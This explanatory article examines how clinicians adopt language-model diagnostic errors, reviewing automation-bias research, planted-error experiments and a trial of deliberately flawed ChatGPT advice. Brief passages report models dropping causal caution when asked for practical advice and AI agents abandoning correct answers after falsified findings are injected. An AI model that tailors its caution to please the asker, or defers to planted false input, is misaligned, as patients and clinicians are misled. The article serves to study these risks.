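# Hallucination by proxy: how clinicians come to repeat a language model's errors in diagnosis

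## How a model's false statement becomes a clinician's judgement

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words it has received. Doctors now use these models to think through difficult cases by typing in a patient's symptoms and test results and asking which diseases could explain them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen of the 17 used AI daily or several times a week, and their most commonly reported use was generating a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that a doctor considers for a patient.

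A language model's answers are fluent and often correct. When one is false, a doctor may still believe it, enter it in the patient's record and pass it on to colleagues who never saw the model's output. In "hallucination by proxy", a clinician adopts a model's false statement and repeats it as his or her own judgement. The phrase is not an established research term. Studies of the behaviour use "automation bias", "over-reliance", "false reliance" or "adherence to wrong advice", and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, uses "false agreement". These terms overlap but are not synonyms. Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while over-reliance usually means the act of accepting wrong advice. Neither covers what the doctor then writes down or tells someone else.

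### What counts as a medical hallucination

A medical hallucination is a fluent statement by a model about a patient or about medicine that is false or unsupported by its sources. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) applies a similar definition as a yes-or-no test. A response passes only if every relevant claim in it is supported by the patient's text and agrees with established medicine, so a single invented laboratory value makes it fail.

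That test suits summaries better than diagnoses. A suggested diagnosis is an inference, and often the record does not contain it yet, which is why the doctor asked. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) has a category that fits diagnoses more closely, the "unsupported assertion", which is a diagnostic, prognostic or treatment claim that goes further than the available evidence allows. On this reading, "pneumonia is possible" may be a reasonable suggestion where "this patient has pneumonia" is a hallucination.

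The plainest kind of hallucination is an invented fact, such as a potassium level that no laboratory measured or a citation to an article that does not exist. Most of the trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed had encountered hallucinations, including fabricated references. A model can also give a wrong diagnosis without inventing a finding. In *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals* (Tandon, 2026), an oncologist describes an AI-generated radiology report that labelled a benign calcification, a harmless deposit of calcium, as early-stage carcinoma. Other errors are omissions. The medical news outlet MDedge quotes the co-founder of a clinical AI company, who had seen summaries that said "no known drug allergies" for patients who did have drug allergies.

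Researchers disagree about whether omissions count as hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as information in a note that is absent from the consultation, and an omission as relevant information from the consultation that is absent from the note. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists "critical clinical omission" among its eight types of hallucination. The allergy example shows why the two are hard to separate. A summary that leaves the allergies out contains no false statement, and so no hallucination by the first definition. Once the gap becomes the sentence "no known drug allergies", the summary contains a false statement that a doctor can repeat.

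An error's severity is separate from its type. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

Medical hallucinations can also be sorted by type of error. The model may get a fact wrong, rely on outdated guidance, connect unrelated findings, skip a step in its reasoning, or make up a source or guideline. The type of error affects how hard it is to catch. A doctor can look up a suspicious guideline in a minute or two, but catching faulty reasoning from true findings means working through the case again, which the doctor consulted the model partly to avoid.

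### From the model's output to the patient's record

A hallucination becomes a clinician's judgement only if five things happen. The model must produce a false statement, and the clinician must read it, fail to catch the error, adopt the claim, and repeat it under their own name.

Some false statements originate in the model and others in the record it works from. A physician in Tandon's interviews described an emergency case in which an AI system suggested acute renal failure because the patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was high, but the value came from a previous admission. Another physician traced a misleading suggestion to notes copied forward from an earlier visit and never corrected. Both outputs were based on data in the record, so neither was an invention in the ordinary sense, but they were still wrong, and nothing in them showed that the data were old.

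The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) six scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models gave no causal verdict in 91.7 to 100% of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when it called for practical advice on the same data. A short follow-up asking them to look again at the causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4 to 100% of cases. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so applying the result to medicine is a guess, though a plausible one. A doctor who asks "What should I do for this patient?" is asking for practical advice, and may get an answer without the reservations that a more academic question would have brought out.

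A model's false output can mislead clinicians only if they read it. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians worked through written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% did so. Fluent wording may lead those who read a false answer to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that fluent, assured language strengthens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Okumura points out that a language model's advice, unlike older automated advice, comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and keeps the same tone across every field. Readers who can't check an answer in a particular field therefore get no hint from the tone that it is weak. One of the German trainees said of the answers that they are "already very elaborate,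 then you tend to rely on it".

Reading a model's output can also trigger biases that doctors had long before computers. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information and adjust too little when more arrives. Premature closure is settling on a plausible diagnosis before considering the alternatives. A diagnosis on the screen can trigger both. If the output names pulmonary embolism, the doctor starts from that diagnosis, and if it also explains the breathlessness and fast pulse, there seems little reason to keep looking. The output can mislead even without a false finding. A physician told Tandon that the AI had emphasised some details and played down others, which made the case look more clear-cut than it was, although all the data were technically correct.

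The doctor can still check the model's statement, but whether they do depends partly on how much work it takes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues that treats over-reliance as a choice. Users weigh the time and mental effort of verifying advice against the risk of accepting a wrong answer, and a rational user doesn't verify when the effort seems to outweigh the risk. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for two predictions of this account, that explanations that are easier to understand can reduce over-reliance and that people engage with explanations more often when good performance earns them more. In a clinic, the doctor has to do the checking, but most of the risk of a wrong answer falls on the patient.

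Even a diligent doctor can miss a wrong answer if they don't know enough about the subject. One trainee told Dreher and colleagues that noticing an error takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Doctors tend to consult a model where their own knowledge runs out, so they ask it most readily about the questions whose answers they are least able to judge. Checking a guideline helps, and the trainees mentioned this check most often. Asking a colleague also helps. Seven of the 17 thought general practitioners were especially open to influence because the field is so broad and because they often work alone, whereas in hospital, as one of them put it, you just call the senior physician.

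In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experimental research on two problems that earlier authors had mostly treated separately. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring a machine that usually works. The two overlap, and they argue that attention plays the central role in both. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

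The evidence that clinicians miss a machine's errors because they are busy is mixed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once, when the system has generally been reliable, and at the end of a shift. But *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias in people doing a single task, which was typically a diagnosis where the machine's answer was hard to verify. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, interruptions and task complexity made no difference to the errors. Lyell and Coiera's explanation is cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, which can be high even when someone has only one thing to do. Their finding seems more relevant to language models, because a doctor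 who reads a model's differential diagnosis in a quiet office is also doing one task, and the answer is hard to verify. However, the older studies mostly concerned alerts and classifiers, not paragraphs of prose.

As models improve, they produce fewer false statements, but clinicians may check the remaining ones less carefully. Total harm could still fall, and probably would if the improvement were large, but it might not fall in proportion to the model's error rate.

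Checking sometimes catches the error. The physician with the creatinine result looked up where the number had come from and ruled out renal failure. A gynaecologist in the same interviews noticed that the AI had read a high vitamin B12 level as a deficiency. However, Tandon's examples are biased towards errors that were caught, because clinicians could only report the ones they had noticed.

When nothing stops the false claim, the clinician adopts it. Research on automation divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. (These differ from omissions in a model's summary.) *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, predicts that models will cause both, and cites a precedent from well before ChatGPT, the interpretations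 that computers print on electrocardiograms. In one study, clinicians accepted a false computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. Those printouts were a few words long and gave no reasoning, so persuasive prose cannot fully explain why doctors accept what a machine tells them.

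Part of the explanation may be that the doctor's job has changed. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer, in which the provider who used to write the diagnosis or the message now accepts, rejects or revises a draft. A statement the provider would once have needed a reason to write now stays in unless there is a reason to change it. Fourteen of the 17 German trainees insisted that the decision stayed with the physician, and one said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Seven nonetheless saw a danger of uncritical adoption, and three of them admitted they had been strongly influenced themselves. Interviews cannot settle how common that is, because a doctor who has adopted a model's diagnosis without noticing will sincerely report an independent judgement.

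The last step is mostly paperwork, in which the doctor enters a diagnosis, signs a note or writes a referral letter that puts a physician's name on the claim. The next reader has good reason to trust it more than a chatbot's text and usually can't find out that it came from one. The trainees mostly used free applications on their own devices, outside the practice's systems, so the record is unlikely to show that a model played a part in the decision. The signed error can also mislead other models. In one of Tandon's cases, the notes that misled the AI were an old mistake that someone had copied forward, and the next model to summarise a record containing a signed hallucination will similarly treat it as a clinician's finding.

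### Why agreement does not prove influence

When a model suggests the wrong diagnosis and the doctor's final answer matches it, the doctor might have made the same mistake alone, so the match is not enough to establish hallucination by proxy. Some patients look so much like textbook examples of a disease they do not have that both a model and a physician will name that disease.

The way doctors use these models makes the problem worse. Nine of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed used AI to verify an assessment they had already formed. One had thought the case through and wanted confirmation. If that doctor was wrong and the model's output contained the same error, the two would have agreed on a wrong diagnosis that did not come from the model.

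To tell whether AI advice influenced a clinician or the clinician already agreed with it, researchers need to know what the clinician would have answered unaided. One method is to ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. Casolin and colleagues compare three schemes for labelling the outcomes. The table gives their labels for cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

| First answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness of reliance | Technology dominance |
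|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer, so a doctor who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant, just like one who gave up a correct diagnosis. The other two schemes distinguish these doctors, and the appropriateness scheme also yields two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. The same paper uses "over-reliance" only for people who abandon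 a correct answer, so two studies can both report over-reliance but have counted different things.

Neither usage is standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty of the 22 studied novices. Doctors have knowledge of their own and are responsible for the outcome, so the measures used in this literature are more useful for studying them than its results are.

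Comparing a doctor's answers before and after seeing the model's output can miss the model's influence in two ways. First, labelling answers only as right or wrong hides a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. If a doctor first thinks of gastritis, then switches to gallstones because the model's output names them, when the patient is having a heart attack, the comparison shows no change even though the model influenced the doctor. Second, a model can do harm by agreeing. A doctor with a wrong first idea might have dropped it after another ten minutes' thought if the output had not confirmed it, but the comparison shows only the same error before and after. Only a comparison with similar doctors who worked without the model would reveal this effect.

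### A worked example

In an invented example, clinicians use a model on 1,000 cases, and its diagnosis is wrong in 100 of them. They read 70 of the wrong diagnoses and ignore the other 30. In 28 of the 70 cases, the clinician's final diagnosis is the same wrong one the model gave.

The acceptance rate is the share of wrong model suggestions read by a clinician that reappear in the clinician's final answer. (Some studies call this adherence.) Here it is 28 out of 70, or 40%. The 30 wrong outputs that nobody opened are excluded because a clinician cannot accept or resist a suggestion without seeing it. Including them would lower the rate to 28% and count unread suggestions as resisted.

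Seven of the 28 would have been wrong in the same way unaided. The other 21 are transferred errors, meaning wrong final answers that the clinician would not have given without the model. They amount to 30% of the wrong outputs that clinicians read, 21% of all wrong outputs, and 2.1% of all cases. Each percentage is correct, but readers can easily misinterpret it without its denominator.

We can't tell which seven of the 28 clinicians would have given the wrong diagnosis without the model, because all 28 saw its output. The number has to be estimated by comparison. If similar clinicians work on the same 70 cases without the model and 10% of them give the same wrong diagnosis, then about seven of the 28 matches would have occurred anyway.

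How much the acceptance rate overstates the number of transferred errors depends on the cases. Suppose the 70 cases are very hard, and 24 of the 28 clinicians would have made the same mistake alone. The acceptance rate is still 40%, but only four errors are transferred. If instead no doctor would make the model's errors unprompted, all 28 are transferred. Nearly all accepted errors that involve invented facts should be transferred, since two independent sources are unlikely to make up the same laboratory value. With common kinds of wrong diagnosis, often most of the clinicians who accept the error would have made it alone.

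The count also leaves out the 900 cases in which the model was right. If its correct suggestions prevented 40 misdiagnoses, the clinic made fewer mistakes with the model than it would have without it. The 21 patients would still have a wrong diagnosis that their doctors would not have made without the model.

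## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice before language models

To find out how often clinicians adopt a machine's errors, researchers need to know which of its suggestions are false and who has read them. The simplest way is to plant errors, which means deliberately putting false statements into the machine's output. Radiology researchers were running such experiments before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, although several of the papers came out later. Most of the advice was a category, a score or a marked area on an X-ray. The later trials with language models build on these designs.

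### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists give each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, a category from a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which was in fact a sham. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes and experience from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

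| Radiologists | Number | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, beginners did almost as well as radiologists with a decade of practice, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right would see little difference between the two groups. Beginners were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, even though 12 of the system's last 40 suggestions were wrong.

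It is less clear how far experience protects a reader. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had falsely flagged. Inexperienced readers called the flagged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms hurt the strongest readers instead. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which the software raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, by 0.016 among the weakest readers but lowered it by 0.145 among the six strongest, who had more correct judgements to lose.

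Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without the system, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may partly reflect harder mammograms among the 12 and is not a count of transferred errors. It is not an acceptance rate either, because a radiologist can reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the study with strong internal validity but cautions against applying its figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

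A later experiment recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that wrong advice can lead radiologists to gather less evidence before they weigh it.

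### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

The term "automation bias" implies that it matters whether the advice comes from a machine. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician received eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a piece of diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a record on par with experts in the field. Each physician received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two. The inaccurate advice included plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis.

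Radiologists performed 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better. The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed an AI had produced it, but they were not measurably less likely to follow it. Doctors' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice.

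The harm in this experiment came from the false information and the findings that supported it. Believing that a machine had produced the information added no detectable harm, though a sample of this size could have missed a small difference. If the result holds generally, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the effect, a dispute that returned with the language-model trials. The experiment also held constant several things that differ in a hospital. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after their own first look at a case and can then discuss it, whereas software may present its answer before they have thought about the patient. A machine can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of patients, so it could do more harm than a mistaken colleague even if each false statement were no more persuasive.

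Physicians in this study said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and any disagreement with inaccurate advice counted as a correct answer, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. "Accuracy" on these cases is therefore the rate at which physicians rejected the advice, which matters when comparing this study with others. The published figures imply acceptance rates of about 50% for the radiologists and 62% for the other physicians. The study had no group without advice, so the number of errors transferred from the advice is unknown.

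Gaube and colleagues also describe some physicians as consistently susceptible. Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 28.3% rejected both. Among the other physicians, the figures were 41.7% and 17.3%. But two pieces of advice are too few to show that a physician is consistently susceptible. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of accepting each piece, about a quarter would have accepted both by chance and another quarter would have rejected both, which is close to the actual result. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

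The particular case seems to have mattered more. Wrong advice did the most damage when the disease was in places that readers of chest X-rays often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the tops of the lungs. In those cases, a physician who checked only the usual places could not correct the advice.

### Biased scores and heatmaps

Clinicians might notice a model's errors if they could see how it reached its answers. Partly for this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

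The clinicians worked through nine vignettes, or short written cases, of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. They assessed the first two vignettes without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. In the next six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Its predictions were ordinary in three of these vignettes and systematically biased in the other three.

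The biases were crude. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, which gives the trial's registration, describes one model that always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and a third for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap as an explanation whenever a score was above 50. The heatmap was a coloured overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the prediction.

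Ordinary predictions raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit against the biased models was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

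The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out a disease in patients who do not have it. That fits models biased towards finding a disease. The model was biased on only one of the three diseases in any vignette, so if the 11.3 points are an average over all three, the loss was probably larger for the disease with the false score.

The heatmaps should have revealed that the models were biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from a patient without pneumonia. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but the bright areas are on the bones because the model had learned to recognise old age from features such as bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such an obvious fault.

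Part of the reason may be that a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not why that evidence matters. When a heatmap highlights bones, for example, a clinician cannot see from it that the model has guessed the patient's age. The clinician has to work out that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then conclude that the score is worthless. Many were not prepared to make that inference, as two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

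Other studies also suggest that explanations of this kind add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion did not significantly increase adherence. Several users commented that the variables in the explanation made no physiological sense, so some clinicians do read explanations critically.

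### Marked regions and saved results

An explanation can also lead doctors to agree with advice faster. In 2022, researchers showed 220 US physicians the eight chest X-ray cases from Gaube and colleagues, with advice from an invented AI assistant that was correct in six cases and wrong in two. The physicians opened each X-ray before they saw the advice. Some then saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease.

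When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the typical example. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice or departed from it, which they called "simple trust" and described as reliance without verification. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. With wrong advice, physicians who saw boxes spent an average of 19.6 seconds on it, compared with 23.5 seconds for the others. The two groups did not clearly differ in how useful they found the advice, so physicians may not have noticed that the boxes were affecting them.

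Overall, these physicians reached the right diagnosis in 25% of the cases with wrong advice. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, physicians rejected wrong advice about 44% of the time on the same X-rays. The later group had to name the correct diagnosis, while the earlier group only had to disagree with the wrong one, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean the later group was more gullible.

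Dratsch also proposed showing users how confident the system is, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The invented assistant did display a confidence level, between 65% and 94%, and there was no evidence that it changed how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. But the researchers had picked the number at random, so it did not indicate whether the advice was correct. A confidence level that was usually low when the advice was wrong might work better.

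How a hospital stores the advice may also matter. In a separate experiment, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time which patients needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session and received results from sham AI programs in the other three. The programs were wrong about the same 12 patients each time, calling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal. The table gives the errors that five of the radiologists made on those 12 patients. It excludes the sixth radiologist, who had not fully believed the cover story.

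| Session | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

This design comes much closer to counting transferred errors because the same radiologists had already read the same X-rays unaided. Nearly all of the missed cancers were new errors. About 60% of the false alarms in the second session would probably have happened anyway, since the radiologists had raised false alarms on half of those X-rays when reading unaided.

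Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed that the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file. The researchers suggest that disagreeing with a machine feels riskier when there is a record of the disagreement. The difference in missed cancers could have been due to chance. Radiologists also missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, although no box appeared on an X-ray that the AI had called normal. The researchers explain this by suggesting that the boxes saved effort on the other X-rays, which left more attention for the ones called normal. This explanation is compatible with radiologists also agreeing with the AI faster when there is a box. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times. Each figure for missed cancers is also based on only 20 readings.

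### When the advice is a paragraph

A BI-RADS category or a marked region is the answer to a question fixed in advance, and the clinician can check it by looking at the image again. A language model's answer may combine a diagnosis with claims about the patient's blood results, the usual course of the disease and what a guideline recommends. The clinician would have to check each of these in a different place. One correct claim can also make the others more believable.

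Gaube and colleagues' study comes closest to the situation with a language model, because its physicians read written findings along with a diagnosis, and the false findings supported the false diagnosis. A language model can produce that kind of support for any patient without an expert to write it. Its reasons are also easier to follow than a heatmap, which could help a doctor spot a bad argument or make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Experiments such as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examine how the form of the explanation affects physicians.

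Text is also easier to pass on. A radiologist who accepts a suggested category still has to write a report in their own words, but a doctor can copy a model's paragraph into the record, including details that played no part in the decision. Doctors can also question a language model, which they can't do with a score. This makes experiments harder to control, because a planted error stays the same for every participant only if nobody can ask the model about it.

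None of these experiments gave clinicians the same false diagnosis both as a score and as a paragraph, so the effect of the prose itself cannot be isolated. Roy and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with AI agents in place of clinicians. Each agent answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool's output and in 10 of 13 after the sentence. Because the supposed source changed along with the format, the difference could be due to the prose, the radiologist's authority, or both.

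## A trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan planted errors in a language model's written advice and offered it to physicians. Their trial, published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), randomised 44 physicians into two groups of 22. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

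Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The comparison group received accurate recommendations for all six vignettes, while the other group received accurate recommendations for three and deliberately flawed ones for the other three. The vignettes came in random order, so physicians couldn't tell from a vignette's position whether its recommendation was flawed.

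The trial's public registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gives an example of such an error from a similar experiment, which tested residents in breast imaging with text from ChatGPT-4 Turbo. For a benign case, one version of the text correctly put the risk of cancer as low, and the other put it as intermediate. An intermediate risk is believable for a breast lesion, and a resident has to recheck the images to find the error.

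### How the researchers scored the answers

For each vignette, the physicians named three leading diagnoses, with findings for and against each, then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The primary outcome was a "diagnostic reasoning" score, but most of it may depend on the choice of most likely diagnosis. In the registry record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, that choice earns 18 points if it is the most accurate diagnosis and nine if it is only reasonable. A plausible diagnosis, a correct finding and a fully correct next step earn one point each. If each of the three diagnoses carries one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, a perfect answer scores 30 points, 60% of them for the most likely diagnosis.

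The original plan weighted the answers differently. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), registered that April, allowed at most two points for the top diagnosis, or about 9% of the total on the same reading. The later record was last updated six days after the trial ended, so it is unclear from that record whether the researchers changed the weights before or after they had the answers. They also reported a separate result for the top diagnosis, which does not depend on the weights.

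| Outcome | Accurate advice in all six cases | Flawed advice in three of six | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The confidence intervals come from the preprint. Both exclude zero comfortably, although the sample is small, with 44 people who each gave several answers.

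The two outcomes overlap because the top diagnosis carries 60% of the marks in the reasoning score. The 14.4-point gap in the top diagnosis therefore accounts for 8.6 points of the 11.6-point gap in the reasoning score. The remaining three points come from the other 40% of the marks, which implies that the physicians with flawed advice did about seven points worse on the rest of their answers. The flawed advice seems to have harmed their choice of top diagnosis more than their list of possibilities and the evidence for them.

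### What the averages hide

Each percentage in the table is an average over six vignettes, but the two groups received different advice in only three. If the errors affected only those three, the gap there was twice the average. The raw gap in correct top diagnoses would be about 29 points instead of 14.4, or about 19 of 66 answers per group, and the adjusted gap would be about 37 points instead of 18.3.

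On the same assumption, and if the vignettes with flawed advice were no harder than the others, these physicians chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. Many evidently rejected the wrong advice or never read it.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A physician who caught a planted error may have distrusted accurate advice in the next vignette and scored lower there, in which case the doubled figure overstates the damage in the flawed cases. Or the physician may have become more careful and scored higher on the remaining cases, which would hide some of the damage. Half of this group's recommendations were flawed, so a physician who read them all had several chances to become suspicious.

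The doubled gap of 29 points also includes people who never saw the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The whole gap must come from them, so the gap among these readers was about 41 points (29 divided by 0.7). This assumes they opened the advice for every vignette. If some opened it for only some vignettes, each flawed recommendation they read had an even larger effect.

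None of these figures is an acceptance rate, because the rubric's marks do not record whether a wrong answer matched the planted error.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) write in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that physicians given incorrect recommendations in the trial lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. This figure is probably too low for the cases with incorrect recommendations, because it averages them with an equal number of cases where the recommendations were accurate. The word "lost" is also questionable because it suggests that the physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

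### Harm from bad advice and loss of good advice

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Its comparison group received accurate advice, which presumably helped, so the gap between the groups reflects both that benefit and any harm from flawed advice. Suppose that physicians would diagnose 70% of some set of cases correctly on their own, 90% with accurate advice and 60% with flawed advice. The gap between the two advised groups would be 30 points, of which 20 would be the benefit of accurate advice and 10 the harm from flawed advice. If physicians would diagnose only 60% correctly on their own, the gap would still be 30 points, but flawed advice would have done no net harm.

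The missing help does not count as transferred error, since those physicians would have been wrong without the model too.

The closest substitute for the missing group comes from an earlier trial by the same team. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared trained physicians in Pakistan who could use a language model with others who had only conventional resources. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Those with the model scored 71.4% on a similar measure of reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it.

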